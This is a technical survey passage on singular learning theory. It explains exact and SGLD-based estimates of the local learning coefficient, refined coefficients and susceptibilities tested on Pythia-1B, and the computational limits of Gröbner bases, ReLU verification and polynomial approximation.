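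For losses with two weights, Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues have an algorithm that always finds the exact local learning coefficient, λ. They applied it to networks that square their activations and use the same 2 × 2 weight matrix, built from two adjustable numbers, in every layer. With all the weights at zero, λ is ¾ for one layer, ¼ for two and 3/124 for five. Each extra layer makes the output depend on higher powers of the two numbers, so the loss is flatter around zero. The five-layer calculation took less than four minutes, but with cubic activations it hadn't finished after an hour.

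Nobody has a practical method for computing λ exactly in a network with thousands of weights. General algorithms for Hironaka's theorem exist, but the best known bound allows their running time to grow faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. The exact results for networks avoid these algorithms by using the special structure of one family, so a new architecture usually needs a new proof. Gröbner bases can compute the corresponding quantity over the complex numbers, but it may not equal λ. For u² + v² + w², λ is 3/2 because the only real zero is the origin, while the complex quantity is 1 because the complex zeros form a surface. Researchers therefore estimate λ numerically for trained networks.

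### Degenerate losses and singular sets of functions

The word "singular" has two meanings here. In singular learning theory, a setting of the weights is singular if some small change to it leaves the function the same to first order. Kohn and colleagues point out that every setting is singular by this definition in the networks they study, simply because we can rescale the neurons. In algebraic geometry, the word describes points of a set such as the neuromanifold. The cusp and the crossing in the previous section are examples, and λ often doesn't drop at such points.

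Two curves show why. Suppose a model has one weight t and computes the point (t² − 1, t³ − t). The curve crosses itself at the origin, which it reaches at t = 1 and t = −1. The squared distance to the origin is (t² − 1)²(1 + t²), which has an ordinary quadratic minimum at both weights, so λ = ½, as at any other point of the curve. Near t = 1 the model covers only one of the two branches, so the other branch doesn't affect λ there. If the model computes (t², t³) instead, the curve has a cusp at the origin. The squared distance is then t⁴ + t⁶, so λ = ¼ at t = 0.

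Graziani (2026), in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, proves the general version for polynomial networks. If the Jacobian has its largest possible rank k at every setting of the weights that computes a given function, then λ = k/2 and m = 1, even if the function is a singular point of the neuromanifold. In one example, three separate families of weights compute the same singular function, and λ is 4, the same as for a typical function of that network. Where the rank drops to r, λ is at most (k + r)/4, provided that every neuron is in use and the function determines the weights up to rescaling and finitely many alternatives. Each lost direction then adds at most ¼ to λ, which is the value for u⁴.

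The reverse can also happen. A network with one input, one hidden neuron and activation function zʳ computes baʳxʳ. Its functions form a straight line, which has no singularities. But when the target is the zero function, the loss is proportional to b²a²ʳ, which gives λ = 1/(2r), while every other target on the line has λ = ½.

The network could also compute the zero function without its hidden neuron. Kohn and colleagues prove that, for activation functions of very high degree, the Jacobian's rank drops exactly at the weights where we could remove a hidden neuron without changing the function. A low λ would then suggest that a smaller network could compute the same function. But for a network with one hidden layer whose widest layer after the input has 100 neurons, the proof requires a degree above 89,100.

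### Bayesian posteriors and gradient descent

Researchers train large networks by gradient descent, not by calculating a posterior. Gradient descent follows one path from one starting point, and Watanabe's formula doesn't predict where that path ends. A region that holds most of the posterior could still be hard to reach, and the path could run straight into one that holds very little. Wang and Murfet acknowledge that the link between the posterior and gradient descent is a hypothesis, not a theorem, though they cite theoretical and experimental evidence for it.

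The objection applies to only part of the theory. The definition of λ by volume doesn't depend on a posterior or a training method, so λ describes the surroundings of a minimum however training reached it. The claim that training tends to reach minima with low λ needs a separate argument.

Kohn and colleagues base their argument on the gradient, which by the chain rule has no component in any direction of weight change that leaves the function the same to first order. There are more such directions where the Jacobian's rank drops, so training has fewer directions in which to move. This is a reason to expect training to slow down near those weights, but not to stop there. The saddle points in the previous section have the same property, and a small push can be enough to leave one.

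Wang and Murfet tested the connection by training small transformers to classify strings of brackets, using data that two rules fit perfectly. One rule checks whether the brackets are properly nested, and the other only whether there are equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Since both rules have zero loss on these data, the theory predicts that the posterior will favour the one with the lower λ. Wang and Murfet estimated how each training example affected the λ of each solution, then changed the mix of examples to raise the λ of the solution they wanted to avoid. When they trained new networks by ordinary gradient methods, the proportion that learned each rule shifted as predicted.

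This is good evidence that calculations about the posterior can predict something about gradient descent, at least in a small model, but weaker evidence that λ was the cause. The examples that mattered most were strings that almost satisfied one of the rules, and changing how often these appear also changes the gradients throughout training. The changed gradients could favour one rule even if the volume around each solution had no influence on which solution training reaches.

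## Estimating the learning coefficient in trained networks

To estimate the learning coefficient λ of a network with millions of weights, researchers randomly sample settings of the weights near the trained ones, favouring those with low loss, and measure how far the loss rises on average. Sampling without favouring low loss and counting the settings that are almost as good as the trained one wouldn't work, because there would be hardly any.

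With one weight w and the loss |w|ᵏ, we can see why this average contains λ. Suppose we draw w with probability proportional to exp(−τ|w|ᵏ), where a larger τ, the inverse temperature, keeps the draws closer to the minimum. The average loss of the draws is then exactly 1/(kτ). Multiplying it by τ gives ½ for w² and ¼ for w⁴, which are their learning coefficients. In general, when τ is large,

τ × (average excess loss) ≈ λ − (m − 1)/log τ,

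where m is the multiplicity. The correction shrinks slowly. For the loss u²v² on the square where u and v lie between −1 and 1, λ is ½ and m is 2, but at τ = 72,000 the left side is still only 0.42.

### The procedure

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, turned this idea into a method for large networks.

1. Start at the trained weights w* and record their average loss L(w*) on n training examples.
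2. Set τ = n/log n.
3. Update the weights many times by the rule w ← w − (ε/2)[τ∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)] + noise. Calculate the gradient ∇L on a small random batch of examples, and give the noise variance ε for each weight.
4. Discard the early updates and average the loss over the rest.
5. Subtract L(w*) and multiply by τ.

This update rule is stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). The gradient term pulls the weights towards low loss, the γ term pulls them back towards w*, and the noise spreads them out. If the steps are small and the run is long, the sampled weights approximately follow a distribution proportional to exp(−τL(w) − ½γ|w − w*|²).

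The choice of τ comes from Watanabe's work on the free energy, which is roughly nL(w*) + λ log n near a minimum. At this temperature, n times the average loss agrees with the free energy to leading order, so subtracting nL(w*) and dividing by log n gives λ.

The differences in loss are small. With a million examples, τ is about 72,000, so a network with λ = 5 would have an average excess loss of 0.00007.

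### How the settings can mislead

| Setting | Too small | Too large |
|---|---|---|
| Step size ε | The weights don't spread far enough, so the estimate is too low | Numerical errors inflate the estimate or make the run diverge |
| Number of updates | The loss is still rising, so the estimate is too low | The run wastes computing time |
| Pull γ | The weights can wander to a region of lower loss | The weights follow the pull and hardly respond to the loss |
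| Inverse temperature τ | Only the steepest directions count | The steps have to be tiny, so the run takes much longer |

Step size and run length are hard to choose together because a loss can be far steeper in some directions than in others. With τ = 1,000, γ = 10 and a quadratic loss with curvature 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another, a step size of 0.000004 makes the steep direction's contribution about 11 per cent too large. At that step size, the starting point's influence in the flat direction takes roughly 25,000 updates to fade.

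Lau and colleagues check for steps that are too large by calculating how often a more exact sampling method would have accepted them, and aim for 90 to 95 per cent. A lower rate calls for smaller steps, although their written advice reverses the corrections for low and high rates. They also recommend running the sampler until the loss is completely flat, because even a slow rise can mean that the learning coefficient is seriously underestimated. In their experiments on linear networks and image classifiers, they discarded the first 90 per cent of each run.

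The estimate can be negative when the starting weights aren't at a minimum, although λ never is. For the loss ½(u − 0.2)² with τ = 100 and γ = 1, starting at u = 0 gives about −1.5 instead of +0.5, because most of the sampled weights have lower loss than the starting point. A stronger pull would hide the problem, but it would also make the estimate less sensitive to the loss.

### The quadratic case

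For a quadratic loss, we can calculate what a perfect sampler would return. A direction with curvature μ adds ½μu² to the loss, so the draws along it follow a normal distribution with variance 1/(τμ + γ). The average excess loss is ½μ/(τμ + γ). If we multiply by τ, write r² for 1/γ and add up all the directions, the estimate is

½ Σ τr²μᵢ / (1 + τr²μᵢ).

The radius r is how far each weight would typically move if the loss had no effect. With curvatures of 100, 1 and 0.01, the contributions are:

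| τr² | μ = 100 | μ = 1 | μ = 0.01 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.045 | 0.0005 | 0.000005 | 0.046 |
| 1 | 0.495 | 0.250 | 0.005 | 0.750 |
| 100 | 0.500 | 0.495 | 0.250 | 1.245 |
| 10,000 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.495 | 1.495 |

The true λ is 1.5, because each of the three curved directions contributes ½. At τr² = 1, the estimate is half that. A direction adds almost its full ½ to the estimate when its curvature is well above 1/(τr²), and almost nothing when its curvature is well below.

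When τr² is very small, each term is nearly proportional to its curvature, so the estimate is about ½τr² times the sum of the curvatures. That sum is the trace of the Fisher information matrix, which describes how fast the network's predictions change with the weights. Statisticians used this matrix long before singular learning theory, so it matters whether the estimates contain information that the matrix does not.

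### Checking against known values

Deep linear networks are the best test of the estimator, because Aoyagi's formula gives their λ exactly. Lau and colleagues randomly generated more than 500 of these networks, with between about a thousand and a hundred million weights, and reduced the rank of about half the weight matrices. The estimates followed the formula closely across all sizes, both at the weights that had generated the data and at weights found by training.

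This is strong evidence that the method can work at scale, but the conditions were favourable. The data were synthetic, with up to a million examples and almost no noise. With γ = 1, τr² was as high as 72,000, so even fairly flat directions counted almost fully. The researchers also tuned the sampler separately for each size of network, and their general tuning advice comes largely from this family of networks.

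Aoyagi's formula also gives the smallest of the local values, whereas the estimator measures the value at one setting of the weights, so the two can differ. For the network with a two-unit bottleneck that computes a 3 × 4 matrix, the formula gives λ = 4 when the target has rank 1. The local value is 4.5 at weights where the spare hidden unit has zero input weights and nonzero output weights.

Lau and colleagues also tested a small ReLU network whose exact λ is unknown. Their estimates agreed with those of a slower sampler that uses all the data at every step and corrects its numerical errors. This shows that using small batches had little effect on the estimates, but it doesn't show that either sampler's estimates equal λ.

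For a ReLU classifier with 1.86 million weights, trained on MNIST, the estimate was about 1,000, compared with 930,000 for a regular model of the same size. Some of that gap probably comes from the settings. The estimate used γ = 100, and with 60,000 examples τ is about 5,500, so τr² is about 55. Any direction with curvature below about 0.02 would then contribute less than half of its full share to the estimate.

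A single estimate of the learning coefficient is hard to interpret, so researchers usually compare estimates made with the same estimator settings. When Lau and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum each lowered the estimate and raised test accuracy. Training loss fell to nearly zero in most of these runs, so it was of little use for telling them apart.

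It is tempting to conclude that training prefers simple functions. Joar Skalse objected in 2023 that this reasoning is circular, because λ measures how simple a function is for one particular network to represent. Lau and colleagues accept the point and give an example. Let f₁ be a simple function, such as the identity, and f₂ a random lookup table, and consider the model

w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x).

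Near w = 1, the squared error relative to f₁ is quadratic in w − 1, so λ = ½. Near w = 0, the squared error relative to f₂ is proportional to w¹⁶, so λ = 1/16. This model therefore favours the lookup table. They suspect that λ is more closely related to ordinary simplicity in real networks, whose weights act more like a program than a dial between two functions, but leave this for future work.

### Stages and single components

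A change in the estimate during training may mark when a network moves to a new solution. We would expect the new solution to have lower loss and higher λ, based on the free energy formula. Lau and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues (2023) saw this pattern in toy ReLU networks, where training loss fell and λ rose in steps. Hoogland and colleagues (2024) used the estimate to detect transitions as transformer language models developed in-context learning, the ability to use earlier parts of a text to predict later ones.

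A single learning coefficient for the whole network doesn't show which part has changed. To estimate a refined coefficient, researchers freeze every weight outside one component, such as an attention head, and sample only the weights inside it. According to Ji and colleagues, George Wang and colleagues (2025) used refined coefficients to separate the roles of attention heads in models whose mechanisms were already known. Urdshals and colleagues (2026) applied estimates of this kind to Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and others have applied them to a reward model with nine billion.

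Refined coefficients don't always add up to the coefficient of the whole. For the loss (u + v)², each weight has a coefficient of ½ when the other is frozen, but the pair also has a coefficient of ½, because the loss depends only on their sum. The whole can also have a larger coefficient than its parts combined when one part is a backup for another. Ji and colleagues give the example of a model that computes a + b − ab, trained to a = b = 1. If either weight is frozen at 1, the other has no effect on the output, so both refined coefficients are 0, and someone who examined one weight at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Together, the weights have the loss u²v², where u = a − 1 and v = b − 1, and a coefficient of ½.

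### Susceptibilities and choosing the training data

A susceptibility measures how the average excess loss of a component would respond if we changed the training data slightly. The average is over the same kind of distribution that the estimator samples. For a component C and a training example x, the susceptibility is

χ = −Cov(excess loss when only C varies, loss on x − average loss).

Researchers can calculate it from samples drawn with the original data, without retraining the network.

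For example, take a single weight u and two kinds of example in equal numbers, A with loss 2u² and B with loss 0. The average loss is u². With τ = 1 and no pull, u and u² both have variance ½, so the susceptibility is −½ for A and +½ for B. It is negative for A because extra A examples keep the weight closer to 0 and reduce its average excess loss.

Wang and Murfet reverse the calculation to find the smallest change in the data that would produce a desired change in the components, a method they call patterning. They put the susceptibilities in a matrix, with a row for each component and a column for each kind of data, and apply its pseudoinverse to the desired change. In the example, the matrix is (−½, ½), so to raise the average excess loss by 0.1, we give A 0.1 less weight and B 0.1 more.

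Wang and Murfet tried the method on a language model with three million parameters. Earlier work had used the singular value decomposition of the susceptibility matrix to pair patterns in the data with structures in the network. The second pair linked repeated text to the induction circuit, a group of attention heads that continues a repeated sequence by copying what followed it the first time. The circuit formed earlier when Wang and Murfet gave more weight to the tokens in this pattern, and later or not at all when they gave those tokens less weight.

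The direction of this effect is unsurprising, because a circuit that continues repetitions should develop faster when repetitions carry more weight. The susceptibilities were useful for identifying the tokens, which could save a lot of guesswork with a circuit that nobody has described yet.

In the bracket experiment from the previous section, Wang and Murfet tried to raise the λ of the unwanted solution by weighting each example roughly in proportion to the difference between its susceptibilities for the two solutions. The theory behind this is less secure than the experimental result. Ji and colleagues prove that multiplying the frequencies of inputs by factors between two positive limits leaves λ unchanged, provided we measure the loss by how far the model's predictions move from those at the minimum. Both bracket solutions fit their training data perfectly, so the theorem should cover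 them as long as the reweighting doesn't remove any kind of string from the data or add a new one. The estimate at a finite temperature does change, because it depends on how steep the loss is. In the example with A and B, λ is ½ for every mixture that contains some A, although the susceptibilities aren't zero. If patterning works by making one solution steeper, ordinary curvature may be enough to explain it.

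### How far the sampler moves a language model

Ji and colleagues compared these estimates with a mechanism they had established separately. They used Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters and 154 publicly released training checkpoints. Each of its 16 layers has eight attention heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 components.

They first tested SGLD with the standard settings of a widely used software library, γ = 100 and τ = 636. They sampled five components and the whole model at four checkpoints, with 160 updates per run. The weights ended up about three or seven times their typical size from where they started, depending on the step size. None of the runs preserved the model's predictions, mostly because with ε = 0.00001 the noise alone moves each weight by about √(160 × 0.00001) = 0.04, and many of the weights are smaller than that.

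At the smaller step size, the estimate was negative in at least 21 of the 24 cases because the gradient had slowly fitted the model to the small set of test examples, which brought the loss below its starting value. With a much lower τ, the noise dominated. In the whole model, the average loss rose from 1.38 to 10.56, and without the gradient it rose to 11.59. Keeping the weights within 5 per cent of their typical size would have required γ ≈ 700,000, and the samples would then have reflected only the pull towards the starting weights.

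These runs were short and used a few thousand predictions from one narrow task. Published estimates on ordinary text may be more reliable, but anyone who reports one should also report how far the sampler moved the weights and how much the predictions changed.

### Comparing geometry with a known circuit

The task was to complete strings of nested brackets such as "( [ ] {", where the next closing bracket must match the most recent opening bracket that is still unclosed. Pythia-1B was only moderately good at this. At positions where a closing bracket came next, its top prediction was correct 59.5 per cent of the time. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are usually also valid there. Among the four closing brackets alone, it ranked the correct one first 86 per cent of the time.

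Ji and colleagues identified a circuit of 26 components without using any loss geometry. They set component outputs to zero to see which components mattered, then worked out what each contributed. The earliest components encode the bracket, and the next ones track which brackets are still open. Later attention heads read off the bracket type that has to close, and the last MLPs turn it into a prediction. To test this account, they removed the directions in which the early components record the open brackets. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4 to 14.8 per cent, whereas removing the same number of random directions left it at about 60 per cent.

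They then measured the loss geometry around each component at every checkpoint. The loss was the difference between the original and altered predictions, which makes every checkpoint an exact minimum. They replaced SGLD with small random changes to one component at a time, and checked that these preserved the predictions. At these settings the estimate is almost exactly proportional to the Fisher trace, so they used the trace instead.

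The main question was whether a component's trace changed at the same times as its causal effect, measured by how much the model's predictions changed when the component's output was set to zero. Changes between neighbouring checkpoints were compared using rank correlation, corrected for the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step. The median correlation over the 144 components was 0.51, and the correlation was positive for 97 per cent of them. A new set of bracket strings gave similar results.

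Most of this correlation was shared across the model. Ji and colleagues found a correlation of 0.50 between each component's trace and the median causal effect of all components, and of 0.26 between each component's trace and the causal effect of another component chosen at random. The trace therefore indicates when components in general are becoming more or less important, but is much less informative about which ones.

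| Measure | Own causal effect | Median effect of all components |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Count of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Sensitivity to scaling the output | 0.97 | 0.12 |

The count in the second row is the quadratic formula at τr² = 1,000,000. It is more specific to each component, but it worked worst for the components inside the known circuit, where the median correlation was only 0.09, compared with 0.47 for those outside it. The researchers suggest that circuit components grow more important by acting more strongly along directions that are already constrained. Such growth leaves a count unchanged, just as λ is ½ for both u² and 100u².

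The sensitivity in the third row measures how fast the predictions change when we scale a component's output slightly. Setting the output to zero is the same scaling taken all the way, so close agreement between the two is almost guaranteed. Computing the sensitivity also doesn't require a learning coefficient. Once Ji and colleagues corrected for sensitivity, the correlation between the Fisher trace and the causal effect fell to 0.07.

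At the final checkpoint, a sampled estimate ranked the components in much the same order as their causal effects, with a correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, the correlation was only 0.16. Both correlations depended on how the researchers scaled the random changes. When the changes had the same absolute size for every weight, the correlations were 0.86 and 0.56, respectively.

It is awkward that the estimate can depend on the choice of coordinates, because λ itself doesn't. In one test, Lau and colleagues rescaled two layers of a ReLU network by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude and got the same estimate every time, but they had to adjust the sampler's steps by hand to match each rescaling. In a trained language model, nobody knows the right adjustment in advance.

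### Whether the estimates add anything to the Fisher information

The sampled estimates at the final checkpoint ranked the components almost exactly as the Fisher trace did, with a correlation of 0.997. A sceptic could reasonably argue that the sampler provides essentially the same information as the trace but takes more computation.

Lau and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They acknowledge that if the random changes follow a normal distribution of fixed width, the average rise in loss is essentially the trace of the curvature matrix, a familiar measure of flatness. But they reply that the distribution around a degenerate minimum is not normal, so a measure that assumes normality can give the wrong answer.

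This happens in the bottleneck network when the target has rank 1 and the spare hidden unit's weights are all zero. The Fisher matrix then has rank 6, and half of that is 3. But λ is 4, because the spare unit adds a fourth-order term to the loss, which doesn't affect the Fisher matrix.

Ji and colleagues measured how much the terms beyond curvature matter near trained weights by evaluating the real loss and its quadratic approximation at the same altered weights. When they changed each weight by about 10 per cent of its typical size, the two differed by a median of 0.65 per cent. At τr² = 10,000, these terms made up a median of 0.03 per cent of the estimate. With changes of about 40 per cent, the gap reached 44 per cent for one MLP, but the network's predictions had changed too much for the measurement to be local.

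The fourth-order terms helped explain the SGLD results when SGLD moved the weights far away, with a correlation of 0.50 after correction for the Fisher trace. But they did not indicate which components were important, since their correlation with a component's causal effect was −0.24. Unlike the local measures, the SGLD results also rose as the model learned to represent the distance to the most recent open bracket. The correlation between this learning and the SGLD results was 0.46 over training as a whole but only 0.02 between neighbouring checkpoints, so it may reflect little more than two slow trends.

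Ji and colleagues measured how much changing one component alters the model's response to another, and compared this with the extra effect of removing both components together. The Fisher matrix can't show this kind of interaction. Pairs within the circuit had a weak positive correlation between the two measures, with a median of about 0.15 on three fresh sets of inputs, compared with about 0.05 for control pairs.

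The estimates are not equivalent to the Fisher trace at every temperature. At large τr², they depend on all the curvatures, as does the count of constrained directions. They should then level off at λ, but in Pythia-1B the count never levelled off, because the curvatures shrink gradually towards zero with no gap between constrained and free directions. Each tenfold increase in τr² multiplied the count by about four, and beyond 1,000,000 it grew even faster. Any single value for a component therefore depends on the τr² at which the researcher stops.

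## Size, rounding and non-polynomial parts: where exact algebra stops

Many of the curvatures in Pythia-1B are close to zero but not exactly zero, and exact algebra depends on that distinction. Exact algebra also needs polynomials small enough to write down, and it can't directly handle the exponentials in a transformer.

### How large the polynomials get

A network with ten layers that square their activations computes a polynomial of degree 2¹⁰ = 1,024. With ten inputs, such a polynomial can have about 3.7 × 10²³ monomials. Running the network takes only ten steps, but an algebra program that expands the polynomial has to store its monomials.

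Low degrees also cause trouble when there are many variables. To count the monomials available to the VI-Net calculations, which had degree at most 5 in 128 variables, we can arrange five dots and 128 dividers in a row. The dots before the first divider give the power of the first variable, the dots between the first and second dividers give the power of the second, and so on. Any dots after the last divider are unused. Choosing places for the five dots among 133 positions gives

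(133 × 132 × 131 × 130 × 129) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 321,402,081,

or about 3.2 × 10⁸ monomials. Storing the value of each at one data point, at eight bytes per value, would take 2.6 gigabytes. For the 4,096 hidden dimensions of Llama 3 8B, the count would be about 10¹⁶.

### What a Gröbner basis costs

A Gröbner basis can contain polynomials of far higher degree than the original equations. For n variables and equations of degree at most d, Peifer, Stillman and Halpern-Leistner (2020), in *Learning Selection Strategies in Buchberger's Algorithm*, quote an upper bound on the degree of

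(2d)^(2^(n+1)).

This bound is doubly exponential in n, meaning that n appears in the exponent of an exponent. For xy = 0 and x² + y² = 1, the bound is 4⁸ = 65,536, but their Gröbner basis in the first section has degree only 3. For quadratic equations in ten variables, the bound is about 10¹²³³.

Peifer and colleagues cite a family of systems of two-term quadratic equations whose Gröbner bases have degree doubly exponential in the number of variables, under every monomial order. With 131 variables, the basis contains a polynomial of degree at least 2³¹, or about two billion.

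For generic coefficients, the degree is much lower if we use grevlex, a monomial order that compares total degree first. The bound is then (n + 1)(d − 1) + 1, which is 12 for quadratic equations (d = 2) in ten variables (n = 10). The polynomials can still be large even in this easy case, because ten variables have 646,646 monomials of degree at most 12.

Peifer and colleagues also measured the computation typically needed for random systems of ten two-term equations of degree at most 5. With one standard strategy, the average number of polynomial additions rose from 32 for two variables to 760 for eight, nearly doubling with each of the last two variables. The number of additions varied widely between systems of the same size. These systems need unusually little computation because every new polynomial, like the original ones, has at most two terms.

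Equations from neural networks may not behave like random ones. *Need Polynomial Systems be Doubly-exponential?* (2016) explains that the doubly exponential growth depends on the dimension of the solution set, and that the computation needed is only singly exponential when there are finitely many solutions. For quadratic equations in ten variables, a bound by Mayr and Ritscher, quoted in *Dimension-Dependent Upper Bounds for Grobner Bases* (2017), gives a degree of about 500 for a solution set of dimension 1, 34,000 for dimension 2 and 2 × 10²⁰ for dimension 5.

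Rescaling symmetries usually add one dimension to the solution set for each hidden neuron, so the equations for a network's weights tend to take more computation to solve. Penalising the weights, or fixing one weight per neuron, removes these extra dimensions and makes the algebra easier.

A better monomial order can also help. In *Learning Fast Monomial Orders for Gröbner Basis Computations*, Bunch, Ergür and colleagues (2026) trained a program to choose orders for systems with finitely many solutions. Compared with grevlex, it reduced their measure of computational work by 71 per cent on average for a system from biology, but usually made no difference for one from computer vision. They also report that the amount of work depends much more on which monomials appear than on their coefficients. For a fixed polynomial network, new training data usually change only the coefficients of the loss,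 so an architecture that is too large for a Gröbner basis computation on one dataset will probably be too large on others.

### Hard questions about ReLU networks

*Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether a ReLU network with one output ever gives a positive value, even with only one hidden layer. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can answer this question in polynomial time for every such network. Proving that the output never exceeds a given limit is hard for the same reason.

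Examining every linear region takes roughly n^(hd) steps for a network with n neurons per layer, h hidden layers and d inputs. With one hidden layer of 100 neurons, that is a million steps for three inputs, 10²⁰ for ten, and 10¹⁵⁶⁸ for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image.

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that no method can do fundamentally better on all networks if the exponential time hypothesis holds. Under this widely used conjecture, certain logic problems take exponential time to solve. The proof starts from a different problem: given a graph whose vertices have k different colours, choose one vertex of each colour so that every chosen pair is joined by an edge. The graph is converted into a ReLU network that has a positive output somewhere exactly when a solution exists. The number of inputs grows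 in proportion to k, so a fast method for networks with few inputs would also solve the graph problem quickly, which the hypothesis rules out.

The same limit applies to finding a network's largest output, even approximately, and to finding the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. Checking whether two different inputs ever give the same hidden activations is easier for a single ReLU layer, where an algorithm takes (d + 1)^d steps times a polynomial in n. For ten-dimensional inputs (d = 10), the first factor is about 2.6 × 10¹⁰, however wide the layer is. Froese and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, deeper networks have no comparable algorithm.

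Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that counting a network's linear regions exactly is intractable even with one hidden layer, although we can quickly tell whether there is more than one. With two hidden layers, it is NP-hard to tell whether there is more than one region, and so whether the network computes a single affine function. The count also depends on how a region is defined. For one network that computes max(−y, min(0, −x)), six common definitions give 3, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 7 regions.

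All these results concern the worst case, and their proofs use specially constructed weights. A trained network may be much easier to analyse. Froese and colleagues mention practical methods such as interval bound propagation, which passes a range of possible values through each layer. Such methods are fast but can be inconclusive. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) always outputs 0, but interval bound propagation gives a range from −1 to 1 because it treats the two neurons separately.

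### Why rounding matters

Symbolic methods repeatedly ask whether a coefficient is exactly zero, and a tiny error can change everything that follows. The first section's Gröbner basis,

xy, x² + y² − 1, y³ − y,

has four common zeros. Suppose rounding turns the last polynomial into y³ − 1.0001y. The first two polynomials still generate y³ − y, so the ideal now contains the difference between the two cubics, 0.0001y, and therefore y itself. Only the solutions (1, 0) and (−1, 0) remain. An error of one part in ten thousand has eliminated half the solutions, just as a small tolerance made approximate vanishing ideals collapse.

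A computer stores a network's weights as exact fractions, so we could in principle calculate with them exactly. The answer would describe the rounding errors along with whatever the network has learned. The number of digits also grows quickly. A 32-bit floating-point weight has up to 24 significant binary digits, and squaring it ten times gives a number with up to 24,576 digits.

Algebra programs often avoid this growth by working modulo a large prime. Peifer and colleagues used 32,003, where ½ becomes 16,002 because 2 × 16,002 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 32,003. This is useful for finding dimensions, but numbers modulo a prime have no meaningful order or size, so the calculation can't show which solutions are real, which ReLU neurons are on, or how far an input is from a decision boundary.

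### What numerical methods can certify

Numerical algebraic geometry starts from approximate solutions and, where possible, proves that exact ones lie nearby. The mathematician Stephen Smale devised a test based on Newton's method. For one equation f(x) = 0, it uses the length of the next Newton step,

β = |f(x)/f′(x)|,

and a number γ that measures the effect of the higher derivatives. For a quadratic, γ = |f″(x)/(2f′(x))|. If βγ is below about 0.157, Newton's method converges rapidly to an exact root within 2β of x.

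For x² − 2 at x = 1.4, β is 0.0143 and γ is 0.357. Their product, 0.005, is small enough to prove that an exact root lies within 0.029 of 1.4. A similar test works for systems of equations. If the equations and the starting point are real, the solution it certifies is real too.

The test doesn't show that we have found every solution. For that we need an upper limit on their number, such as the Euclidean distance degree. The earlier robustness example, with the input (3, 3) and the boundary x₁x₂ = 1, has at most four critical points, so certifying four separate solutions would prove that the safe distance is √7.

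Repeated roots are a more serious problem. For x², β is |x|/2 and γ is 1/(2|x|), so their product is ¼ at every nonzero x, and the test fails however close x is to the root. This is reasonable, because a tiny change to x² can split the root in two or leave no real root at all. Kera, Ishihara and colleagues note in *Learning to Compute Gröbner Bases* (2023) that repeated solutions are exceptional among systems with finitely many solutions, so a random error will usually destroy them.

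Numerical methods can generally certify properties that survive small errors. If a Jacobian has a 10 × 10 submatrix whose determinant is clearly not zero, its rank is at least 10. But if the Jacobian has at least 11 rows and 11 columns, no calculation from rounded entries alone can prove that its rank is exactly 10, because that requires every 11 × 11 submatrix to have a determinant of exactly zero. Whether a minimum is degenerate depends on the same kind of equality.

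### Softmax, normalisation and smooth activation functions

Not every non-polynomial component takes us outside algebraic geometry. Marchetti and colleagues point out that models with fractions and roots can still have a neuromanifold that polynomial equations and inequalities describe. For example, a normalisation step may divide a vector x by its length r. We can make r an additional unknown and write

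r² = x₁² + … + x_d², r ≥ 0, r·yᵢ = xᵢ,

where y is the normalised vector. The price is an extra unknown for every normalisation.

With normalisation, the network's output is no longer a polynomial in its input, but some of the earlier analysis can still apply. If a bilinear layer immediately follows the normalisation step above, each output is xᵀBx/xᵀx. The eigenvectors of B with the largest and smallest eigenvalues still give the largest and smallest outputs.

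Softmax, swish and tanh involve exponentials, so extra unknowns can't turn them into a finite system of polynomial equations. If y = eᶻ, no nonzero polynomial in y and z is zero for every z, because eᶻ grows faster than any power of z. Dimension still makes sense for networks that use these functions, and the learning coefficient requires only an analytic loss. But there may be no degree or Euclidean distance degree to limit the number of solutions.

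### Replacing functions by polynomials

A polynomial approximates an activation function well only on a bounded range. From −1 to 1, the best quadratic approximation to ReLU is

1/16 + z/2 + z²/2,

with an error of at most 1/16. Outside the range it soon fails. At z = −10 it gives about 45 instead of 0.

Because ReLU has a corner at zero, a polynomial needs a high degree to approximate it accurately. Reducing the error to 0.001 takes a degree of about 140, and ten such layers would give a polynomial of degree 140¹⁰, about 3 × 10²¹. Smooth activation functions need much lower degrees, but the input range still matters. At z = 3, the Taylor polynomial of tanh up to z⁵ gives 26.4, whereas tanh is 0.995. *NN2Poly* (Morala, Cifuentes and colleagues, 2021) uses a Taylor expansion at each layer to convert deep networks into polynomials, and constrains the network during training to keep the calculation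 manageable.

Even a crude polynomial replacement can preserve information about which input directions a network needs. Belrose and Rigg fitted a linear function to their MNIST network and used it to find the ten most important input directions. When they removed four of these directions from the images, the original network's accuracy fell below 50 per cent. Removing all ten reduced accuracy to near chance, although people could still read the digits.

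Approximation also preserves some properties of the whole neuromanifold. The covering number is the smallest number of balls of a given radius that cover a set. If every function in one neuromanifold lies within δ of a function in another, we can cover the first with the balls that cover the second by adding δ to their radius. Marchetti and colleagues report that Zhang and Kileel used polynomial approximations in this way to bound the covering numbers of ReLU networks.

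Dimension and symmetry are less robust. For positive w, a single ReLU neuron computes

v·max(0, wx) = vw·max(0, x),

so only the product vw matters and the functions form a one-dimensional set. With the quadratic replacement, the neuron computes

v/16 + vwx/2 + vw²x²/2.

The constant term now determines v, and the next term determines w, so the set has two dimensions and the rescaling symmetry has disappeared. A more accurate polynomial doesn't restore the symmetry, because the only polynomials that scale as ReLU does are multiples of z, which approximate ReLU poorly.

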